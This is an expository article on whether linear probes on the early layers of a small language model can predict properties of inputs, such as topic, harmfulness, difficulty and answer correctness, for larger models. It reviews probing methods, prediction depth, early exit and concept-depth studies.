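# Whether the early layers of a small model predict properties of inputs that larger models process

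## What the question asks and how a layer is read

A neural network processes an input in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer represents the input as one or more lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Simple statistical tools can often recover facts about the input from these numbers, such as the topic of a text or whether a request is harmful. It is much less clear how well this works when the network is small, the layer is early, and the input is one that a larger network will process.

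The question matters in practice because running a few layers of a small model costs very little compared with running a large one. If the small model's activations contain enough information, an operator could use them to predict whether a request is dangerous, whether the large model will probably answer it correctly and how long the answer will be, all before paying to run the large model. The operator could then filter requests or decide which of several models should handle each one.

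### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains their computation step by step. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector. The vector has 2,048 entries in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

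Each layer then changes every token's vector in two moves. The attention block compares the token with the tokens before it, decides how much weight each deserves, and adds a weighted mixture of their (transformed) vectors to the token's own. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time: it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. If h_ℓ stands for a token's vector after layer ℓ, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step as

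h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "she sat on the river bank" as in a sentence about mortgages. Only attention can add information from "river" to it. A fact that requires several such combinations, such as that the sender is indirectly asking how to launder money, may take several layers to compute. This is the basic reason to doubt that early layers hold much information about abstract properties.

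An early, or shallow, layer here means one in roughly the first third of the network. Since networks differ in depth, researchers often compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer's position divided by the number of layers. Layer 4 of 16 and layer 20 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.25. The relevant activations come from prefill, the single pass in which a language model processes the prompt before it generates any output.

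### What an early layer costs

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the context. The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows layer by layer. Stopping after a quarter of the layers therefore saves about three quarters of the computation.

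*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of operations needed to process a prompt of S tokens as about 2 × 10⁹ · S + 65,536 · S² for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.4 × 10¹¹ · S + 1,310,720 · S² for Llama 3.3 70B. For 500 tokens, the small model needs about 1 trillion operations and the large one about 70 trillion. If the small model stops at layer 4 of its 16, the ratio of its operations to the large model's is roughly 1 to 280.

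The tool that reads the activations adds almost no computation. The simplest one that McKenzie and colleagues tried uses 8,192 operations per token on the 70B model. They report computational savings of six orders of magnitude over monitors that are themselves language models, but that figure assumes that the 70B model is already running to answer the user, so producing the activations takes no extra computation. A separate small model would have to be run just to produce activations, which reduces the saving to a still worthwhile factor of hundreds.

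### Three meanings of "predict"

Suppose a researcher reads the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, the reader model, to predict the processing or behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B, the target model. The claim that the reader's early layers "predict" properties of the target's inputs could mean at least three things.

The question could be whether a property is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can identify it from the small model's activations at an early layer, for example by telling a text about sport from one about politics. Testing this requires only one network, one layer and a set of labelled texts, so the larger model is not involved.

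The question could also be whether the activations of the two networks resemble each other. Comparing the activation vectors entry by entry won't work because they have different lengths. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, also point out that neurons may have entirely different roles in two networks of the same design that were trained separately. They describe how Raghu and colleagues addressed this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of one network's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted combinations of the other's.

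Finally, it could mean that the reader's activations predict what the target will do. *LLM Router* (2026) tests a claim of this sort by using the prefill activations of one model, the "encoder", to predict whether a separate target model will answer correctly. This method can estimate the success of commercial models whose internals are closed. However, it reads only the upper half of the encoder's layers, so a good result doesn't show whether early layers would work too. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) uses the prefill of a small model to predict both task success and the number of tokens.

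These claims are logically independent. Topic could be perfectly decodable from both networks even if they encode it quite differently. Two networks could share most of the variation in their activations while the small remainder determines whether the larger one solves an integral correctly. A small model's activations could also predict the large model's failures without any deeper resemblance between the two, simply because long and convoluted prompts cause errors in most models and length is easy to decode from activations.

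The kind of property also matters. Topic and harmfulness are properties of the input, so a label given to the text once holds whichever model processes it. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o label conversations as high- or low-stakes, and those labels would have served equally well for a different target. For such fixed properties, the larger model is mostly irrelevant. If the reader's early layer shows that a request concerns explosives, that remains true when the target processes the request.

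Both the correctness and the length of a model's answer depend on the input and the model. Labeling an input for correctness requires running the target model and grading its answer, and the label can change with a different target. A predictor can still score well by detecting general difficulty, because many models fail on the same prompts. A more informative test uses prompts that one target model answers correctly and another doesn't, since general difficulty can't explain that difference.

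### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio introduced probes for image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network, trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations, and compared the set of probes to thermometers at different locations. For an activation h and several classes, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of learned weights, b a vector of learned offsets, and softmax a function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two classes this reduces to

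p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector with one weight per entry of h, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1. Then w · h = 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8, the score is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, and σ(1.8) ≈ 0.86. If the property is harmfulness, the probe's estimate is an 86% chance that the prompt is harmful.

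To find w and b, the researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations of one layer, and starts from arbitrary weights. The loss on each example is −ln of the probability that the probe assigned to the true label (the cross-entropy). If the prompt above was harmless, the true label had a probability of 0.14, so the loss is about 1.95. Training then shifts w by a small multiple of −(p − y)h, where y is 1 or 0 for the true label, and shifts b by the same multiple of −(p − y). With a step size of 0.1, w becomes about (1.43, −0.40, 1.96), b becomes −1.09, and the probability for this prompt falls from 0.86 to 0.82. The researcher repeats this step many times over many examples, then tests the final probe on examples not used in training. To predict a quantity such as answer length, one can drop σ and minimise squared error instead.

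Training the probe does not change the network's weights. The training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Storing the network's activations makes training faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through their network, but could read the stored activations for 6,000 images per second from disk.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. A layer cannot add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether it is linearly decodable, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A linear probe that fails at layer 3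 therefore shows only that the information is not linearly decodable there.

### From many tokens to one score

A language model has one activation per token, but a question about the whole prompt needs one answer, so pooling reduces the activations to one. Mean pooling averages the activations of all the tokens before the probe scores them. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the tokens' scores. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. If a three-token prompt has scores of 1.8, −0.6 and −1.5, the mean score is −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.48. The last token alone gives a probability of 0.18.

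One reason to read the last token is that only it can draw on the whole prompt, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *LLM Router* compares the two methods and treats the last token as an upper bound on what any single position can hold. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that their last-token probe did consistently poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations, while the mean and two kinds of weighted average did best. They suggest that the stakes often depend on every token of the conversation. Their probes read layer 31 of 80, a relative depth of 0.39. The last token's disadvantage would probably be larger in a shallower layer, where it has had fewer rounds of attention to collect information from earlier tokens, but their experiment does not test this.

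### AUROC

A probe outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". AUROC (also AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without fixing that threshold. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.86, 0.70 and 0.40, and three harmless ones score 0.65, 0.30 and 0.10. There are nine ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one (0.40 against 0.65), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

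A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The attention-weighted probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.95 on their development data. When they allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to trigger a probe, their best one caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test data, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would raise about ten false alarms per thousand conversations and miss the high-stakes one more often than not. This is tolerable for a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger monitor, but much less so for a system that blocks users outright.

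### Why a high score can mislead

With enough capacity and data, a probe may learn the task on its own, using the activations as little more than a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, using part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must sort each word into one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its category.

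Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had nearly the same accuracy on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although their 71.2% on random tags suggests that they can memorise too.

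Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it, so higher accuracy on an early layer does not necessarily mean that the layer represents grammar better.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a random-tag task for a probe that other tests had marked as highly selective, and questions the assumption that random labels guarantee the activations lack the information needed to solve the control task. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the method suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is unclear. This matters here because harmfulness and difficulty are properties of whole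 prompts. One way around the problem is to shuffle the true labels among inputs that share some other feature the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone carries some information about success. It trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of prompts could presumably use prompt length or source dataset in place of position.

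A selective probe can still use shortcuts in the data. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write high- and low-stakes examples, the texts relied too much on particular words. They changed the procedure and used a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that occur in a text, to remove examples that could be classified by words such as "minor" or "trivial". Without that step, a probe might have scored very well by learning a short list of words. A surface baseline, which uses only words, length or format, shows how well such cues predict the label on their own. An out-of-distribution test, on data from sources the probe never trained on, shows whether the signal still holds when the style changes.

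Even a sound probe on clean data doesn't show whether the network uses the property the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method, since the probe and the network are trained separately and for different purposes. He cites work in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a property was useless for the task, and probes could still recover it. He also describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations. Erasing a property that probes had predicted accurately did not always reduce the model's performance by much.

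More recent interventions also suggest that a probe can read information the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B by splitting the model's activations into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, whereas removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. In a vision transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the object tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe could easily read the count from those tokens, but they no longer influenced the answer.

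A probe can be useful for prediction even if the small model never uses the information the probe finds. A filter for harmful requests, for example, needs only a reliable signal. But the probe's score alone doesn't support a claim about mechanism, such as that the large model must rely on information because a probe can find it in the small one.

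## Image classifiers and the layer at which a prediction settles

Alain and Bengio's probes give one error rate per layer, averaged over all images. This average hides large differences between images. A clear photograph may be easy to classify after a few layers, while the prediction for a blurred one may stay uncertain until the end of the network. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured these differences by finding the layer at which the prediction for each image settles. They then checked whether images whose predictions settle late in one network also settle late in others, which was an early test of whether one network's layers reveal how hard an input is for another.

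### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues read each layer with a k-nearest-neighbour probe, which has no weights to train. They run the training images through the trained network and store each layer's activations. To classify an image at a given layer, the probe finds the 30 stored activations closest to the image's activation and returns the most common label among them. They place probes on the raw pixels, after each of several successive layers, and on the final output. ResNet18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, has 11 probe positions, numbered 0 to 10.

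Let c_ℓ be the class that the probe at position ℓ returns, and ŷ the class that the network finally outputs. Then

prediction depth = the smallest ℓ for which c_m = ŷ at every position m ≥ ℓ

This example uses an invented network with six positions and two photographs of horses. The numbers in brackets are the votes, out of 30, for the winning class.

| Probe position | Clear photograph | Dim photograph |
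|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | deer (11) | deer (10) |
| 1 | horse (17) | horse (12) |
| 2 | horse (24) | horse (13) |
| 3 | horse (28) | deer (14) |
| 4 | horse (30) | horse (15) |
| 5 (output) | horse (30) | deer (22) |

The network classifies the clear photograph as a horse, and every probe from position 1 onwards returns the same class, so the depth is 1. It classifies the dim photograph as a deer. Two probes before position 4 also return "deer", but the probe at position 4 does not, so the depth is 5. The dim photograph has a depth even though the network misclassifies it, because the measure compares the probes with the network's output, not the true label.

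Linear probes would have worked badly here. In VGG16, another image classifier, a linear probe could separate all the training images by class after the first layer, so the prediction for every training image would have seemed to settle almost immediately.

### Agreement between networks

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on four collections of small images: Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and CIFAR100 (a hundred classes). The MLP is a simpler design without the convolutions that the other two use to detect local patterns. For each of the twelve combinations of design and image collection, they trained 250 networks, each with a different random 10% of the images held out for validation, and 25 more on the full training set.

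The average layer at which a prediction settled was earliest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Images whose predictions settled at the input looked typical of their class, while those whose predictions settled only at the output were confusing or had the wrong label.

Baldock and colleagues describe prediction depth as "highly consistent" between random seeds and between architectures on all four datasets. The correlation was stronger between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP, which they attribute to the first two both using convolutions. Accuracy may also matter, since both convolutional networks reached 83% on CIFAR10 and the MLP only 59%. Their histograms compare each image's average depth over 250 networks of one architecture with its average over 250 of another. Averaging removes much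 of the noise, so two individual networks would presumably agree less.

In an experiment that comes closer to prediction, Baldock and colleagues compared each test image's depth in a single ResNet18 with how often 24 other ResNet18s agreed on the image's class. The other 24 agreed less on images whose predictions settled later in the first network. The layers of one network can therefore carry information about how others behave, but all 25 had the same design, size and training data. None of the comparisons pairs a small network with a much larger one of the same kind.

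*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) reports that neural networks learn the images of a dataset in a similar order. That order correlates only weakly with the order in which AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak linear classifiers, learns them. This suggests that the networks agree partly because they are the same kind of learner, not only because some images are hard for any classifier, which supports using one neural network to study another.

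### Accuracy, confidence and learning speed

Networks classify images correctly more often when the prediction depth is low, but depth is more closely related to agreement between networks than to correctness. Baldock and colleagues measured the share of networks that predicted the most common class for each held-out image, and found that the minimum share fell roughly linearly as depth increased. Nearly all the networks predict the same wrong class for some images with a low prediction depth.

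Networks also tend to be less confident about images whose predictions settle at later layers. One measure of confidence is the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores before the softmax. Across 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR10, the correlation between an image's average depth and the logarithm of its margin was −0.70. It was −0.69 for an estimate of the smallest change to the image that would change its class.

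To test this link, Baldock and colleagues trained networks to tell horses from deer, using a training method that doesn't reward confidence. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images separated by class only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

Images that settle in early layers also tend to be the ones that the network learns early in training. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training images random labels. Early in training, VGG16 tended to assign these images to their true classes, and it learned the false labels only later. The finished network's layers followed the same order, with earlier probes more often predicting the true class and later ones the false label. Gupta et al. (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks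 via Model Stitching*, also find that deeper layers dominate memorisation. In their work, a network with noisy early layers and noise-free deeper ones could not memorise the false labels perfectly.

### Training images and validation images

Each of the 250 networks held out different images, so Baldock and colleagues could measure every image's depth both in networks that had trained on it and in networks that had not. The two depths often differ, and comparing them distinguishes several kinds of difficulty.

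Among the CIFAR10 birds, predictions for small garden birds settled in early layers, whether the images were held out or used in training. Predictions for birds in flight against a blue background settled early when the images were held out, but usually as airplanes, and settled late when the network had trained on them with the label "bird". Predictions for ostriches settled late when the images were held out and early when they were used in training, where the label resolved the ambiguity. Predictions for unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird settled late in both cases.

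A new input has only a validation depth, because the network has never trained on it. We can't tell from a low validation depth alone whether the network has correctly classified a garden bird or misclassified a flying bird as an airplane.

Baldock and colleagues also selected the 100 images that most strongly showed the ostrich pattern. ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly when they were held out, while the probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. Part of this gain probably comes from the selection itself, which uses the depth in training and so depends on the true label. An operator therefore couldn't pick out such images among new ones.

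### Measuring depth is not forecasting it

Computing prediction depth requires the final output and every later probe, so the whole network must run first. In the invented example, the first three probes return the same classes for both photographs. Someone who stopped at position 2 would see only a difference in votes, 24 against 13.

The early vote counts may be useful for prediction. Baldock and colleagues found that confidence was low in the early layers for ambiguous images and rose steadily for easy ones. But images that looked like another class passed through the layers much as easy ones did, so early confidence would not reveal errors on those images. They did not test how well early votes predict the depth at which a prediction settles.

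Later work has mostly still used a full forward pass. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses prediction depth in a tool for inspecting trained networks, alongside a measure of how much human annotators disagree with the given label. In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) predict the errors of vision transformers from how the evidence for each class changes across layers. This takes a single forward pass, so it adds little computation if the network is running anyway, but it isn't a forecast from early layers.

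*When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026) tests the effect of stopping a network partway. It places linear probes at 12 points in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. An image counts as decided at the first point whose prediction stays the same at the next two. Unlike prediction depth, this rule doesn't require the network's final output, so it can be used to stop the network early. On ResNet-50 it reduced the running time from 49.5 to 28.7 milliseconds, but accuracy fell from 76.15% to 34.68%. About 97% of the images decided at one of the first three points were misclassified. Requiring high confidence instead of a stable prediction kept accuracy at 73.65% but reduced the running time by less than 1%.

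The early probes in this experiment did little better than guessing. At the second point in ResNet-50 the average loss was 6.78, compared with ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 for assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes. Agreement between probes this weak means very little. The probes also average each feature over the whole image, which discards its position and may make the early layers look less informative than they are.

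### Prediction depth in language models

A language model predicts a next token rather than an image class, so its layers need a different probe. The "logit lens" applies the model's own final scoring step directly to an earlier layer. This often fails because layers represent information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore train a correction for each layer ℓ:

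tuned lens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W_U

LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step, and W_U is its matrix for producing token scores. A_ℓ and b_ℓ are the correction, trained to make the result match the final layer's prediction as closely as possible. Prediction depth is then the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing.

Belrose and colleagues applied this to Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters and 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints. They compared each question's prediction depth with the checkpoint after which the model's answer no longer changed. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.156 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, to 0.660 on PiQA, a test of physical common sense. The link between depth and learning speed found in image classifiers therefore also appears in this model, although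 its strength varies a lot between tasks. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't test whether depth agrees between models of different sizes.

Language models also tend to settle late. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) followed the probability of each word through the layers of ten models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model, the probability did not complete 90% of its change until the last fifth of the layers. They therefore used an average layer instead, weighting each layer by how much the word's log probability changes there. People read late-settling words more slowly than equally improbable words that settle early. The effect is small and varies between collections of text, but it suggests that late settling reflects something about the word as well as the model.

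The layer at which a prediction settles does not directly measure how much computation a problem needs. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that easier tasks finish in shallower layers. On multiple-choice questions, early layers move the valid options near the top of the ranking, and later layers choose among them. However, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) finds that Qwen 3 models seem to use a fixed number of layers regardless of how many steps a problem involves. Both findings could be true if a model uses the same layers for every problem but reaches easy answers in earlier ones.

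### Early exit

Early exit uses the idea of settling to save computation. The model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction seems good enough. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) explains that the decision to stop can come from a small classifier or from the model's own output step applied to that layer.

When one token stops at an early layer, later tokens that continue to deeper layers need to attend to activations that the model never computed for it. Some systems replace the missing activations with values derived from the layer where the earlier token stopped. The best layer to stop at also varies within an answer. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that choosing an exit for each token works significantly better on school mathematics problems than choosing one for the whole sequence. A prompt may therefore have no single depth that a reader model could predict.

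The savings from early exit are smaller in many newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated an upper limit on these savings by comparing each layer's token scores with the final layer's, which a real system would not yet have when deciding whether to exit. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers while losing at most about five points of accuracy. The figure was 0.18% for Llama 3 8B and zero for Qwen2 7B, but 7.26% for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. None of these models was specially trained for early exit, and such training can improve the results.

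Wei and colleagues found that larger models are generally better suited to early exit. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* reports that, among its image classifiers, the average decision came at position 7.4 in ResNet-18, compared with 5.5 to 5.6 in the two larger networks. If a small reader model settles its own predictions relatively late, its early layers are a poor place to look for its final prediction, though they may still contain simpler information about the input.

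## The depth at which concepts become readable in language models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used nine yes/no classification datasets and nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to test how early a language model's layers contain simpler information. They report that linear probes can identify simple concepts from shallow layers, but can identify complex concepts only from deeper layers or not at all. They call this pattern "concept depth".

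### Nine models and nine datasets

The models come from three families: Google's Gemma (2B and 7B), Meta's Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Alibaba's Qwen (five sizes from 0.5B to 14B). They have 18 to 40 layers. Jin and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty on large weights. They used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

Three of the datasets concern facts. Cities contains statements that place a city in a country, CommonClaim contains common-knowledge claims, such as the false claim that a chicken has two right wings, and Counterfact contains other true and false statements. Four concern emotion or tone. STSA and IMDb contain film reviews, Sarcasm contains news headlines, and HateEval contains tweets. The last two require reasoning. StrategyQA contains questions with unstated intermediate steps, such as whether hamsters provide food for any animals.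 Coinflip contains questions about whether a coin is still heads up after each person listed either turns it over or doesn't.

Jin and colleagues treat an accuracy of 0.7 as the threshold for comprehension. On the emotion datasets, accuracy rises in the first layers and levels off around the middle. In Gemma 7B, the IMDb probe scores 0.73 at the first layer, 0.90 a quarter of the way through and 0.93 at the halfway point. The HateEval probe starts at 0.74 and ends at only 0.82, perhaps because hateful words reveal much of the answer before the model has combined them with other words. On Cities, where no single word shows whether a city is in the stated country, the first-layer probes of most models score slightly below 0.5, but Gemma 7B's probe reaches 0.95 by a quarter of the depth.

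Scores on the two reasoning datasets peak in the middle layers. On Coinflip, Llama 2 7B rises from 0.55 at the first layer to 0.92 at half depth, then falls to 0.82 at the last layer. On StrategyQA, the same model peaks at about 0.74. Qwen 0.5B reaches only 0.64 on StrategyQA, two thirds of the way through, and falls to 0.58 at a relative depth of 0.83. Scores on StrategyQA therefore don't reliably pass the threshold at any depth.

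An accuracy threshold can make a concept seem to become readable too early or too late in a model. On CommonClaim, the probe on Llama 2 7B's first layer has an accuracy of 0.74, and Jin and colleagues conclude that models grasp this dataset in shallow layers. But the probe almost always predicts the more common label, and its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is only 0.03. On STSA, the probe a quarter of the way through the same model has an accuracy of only 0.51 but an AUROC of 0.91. It ranks positive reviews above negative ones very well, but its cut-off is in the wrong place.

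Depth is also less closely linked to complexity than the name "concept depth" suggests. Jin and colleagues estimated each dataset's difficulty by having three chat models answer the questions directly. Their average accuracy ranged from 0.59 on Coinflip to 0.94 on IMDb. Sarcasm was harder than StrategyQA by this measure (0.66 against 0.70), yet probes a quarter of the way through Gemma 7B score 0.89 on Sarcasm and 0.62 on StrategyQA. Sarcastic headlines may have a recognisable style that a trained probe can use even when a chat model answers badly.

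The prompts may also make the concepts easier to find, because each includes an instruction about the property, such as a request to judge whether a review is positive or negative. An operator screening ordinary requests wouldn't normally add a question for every property of interest, and without those questions the activations might represent the properties less clearly. The experiments don't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the text.

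### Model size and the first quarter of the layers

Jin and colleagues report that larger models within a family generally reach a higher peak accuracy and level off at a smaller relative depth. The Coinflip dataset is an exception to both patterns. At half depth, Llama 2 13B scores 0.83 on it and the 7B model scores 0.92, and in the Qwen family the larger models level off later. Coinflip has only 500 examples, so differences of a few points mean little.

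To find where accuracy levels off, Jin and colleagues divide each layer's accuracy by the previous layer's and look for ratios within 3% of 1. Their formula selects the last layer that meets this condition, which would be the final layer on a curve that rises early and then stays flat. They report early layers for such curves, so they presumably applied a different rule. The accuracies at fixed depths are easier to interpret.

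Part of the size trend could also come from dividing each layer's position by the total number of layers. Suppose a concept becomes readable at layer 10 in every Qwen model. That is a relative depth of 0.42 in the 1.8B model, which has 24 layers, and 0.25 in the 14B model, which has 40. The concept would seem to become readable earlier in the larger model, even though it took 10 layers in both.

Qwen 0.5B and 1.8B both have 24 layers, so comparing them avoids this problem. At half depth, the larger model's probes are more accurate on Cities (0.975 against 0.935), STSA (0.895 against 0.846) and IMDb (0.914 against 0.884). At a quarter of the depth, most of this advantage disappears, and on Cities the smaller model is well ahead. The table gives the probe accuracy at this depth for these two models and four others.

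| Dataset | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.985 | 0.731 | 0.583 |
| Counterfact | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.763 | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| HateEval | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.809 |
| IMDb | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| StrategyQA | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.657 | 0.676 | 0.583 | 0.607 |

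At this depth, concepts are almost as readable in Gemma 2B as in Gemma 7B. The two models' accuracies are within 0.03 of each other on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, CommonClaim, their accuracies differ more, but their AUROCs are almost equal (0.683 and 0.687). The gap between smaller and larger models is wider in the Llama family, particularly on Counterfact.

A model's family can matter more than its size. The model that Jin and colleagues label Qwen 7B scores 0.81 on Cities and 0.78 on STSA at a quarter of its depth, while Gemma 2B scores 0.94 and 0.87. Someone choosing a reader model should test several small models at the intended layer, because a model's size and its accuracy at its best layer are poor predictors of how much its early layers contain.

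For sentiment and hate speech, an early layer of a small model does only slightly worse than its last layer. At a quarter of its depth, Gemma 2B scores 0.79 on HateEval and 0.88 on IMDb, compared with 0.80 and 0.94 at its last layer. On StrategyQA, which needs several steps of reasoning, all six models score below 0.7 at a quarter of their depth. These include Llama 2 13B, so using a larger model's early layers wouldn't solve the problem.

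Compressing a model's weights to save memory may mean that concepts become readable only in deeper layers. When Jin and colleagues stored Gemma 2B's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, accuracy on STSA and Sarcasm rose more slowly across the layers, whereas 16 bits made little difference. Placing a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the text also delayed the rise.

### Syntax before semantics

The idea that different layers specialise in different kinds of information predates these models. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a language model in which each token can attend to the words on both sides of it. They froze the 24-layer version and trained probes for eight tasks, from tagging parts of speech to resolving coreference (identifying expressions that refer to the same person or thing).

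They located each task in the network in two ways. First, they gave a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights s_ℓ, which sum to one. Averaging the layer numbers with these weights gives

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, then, counting from layer 1,

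expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Tenney and colleagues found that, by both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, probes on the early layers wrongly identified Toronto as a place. Probes on later layers identified it as an organisation (the team), after the probes for semantic roles had marked it as the thing being smoked.

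For most tasks, however, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, a relative depth of at most 0.29. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that simple statistics are enough to guess many cases, and only the harder ones need deep layers. A probe on early layers could score well on average and still fail on ambiguous inputs, which may be the ones an operator most wants to catch.

Each task appeared at roughly the same relative depth in the 24-layer BERT model as in a 12-layer version, a pattern described as a "stretching effect". This supports matching layers by relative depth, at least within BERT. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, however, the larger models tended to level off at a smaller relative depth.

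Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that this layered order "lacks conclusive empirical support". They tested how well the published results matched the supposed order of the tasks. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with that order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The expected layer correlated strongly with it (r = 0.933), but a measure of how unevenly each task's gains were distributed over the layers also correlated strongly, though negatively (r = −0.869).

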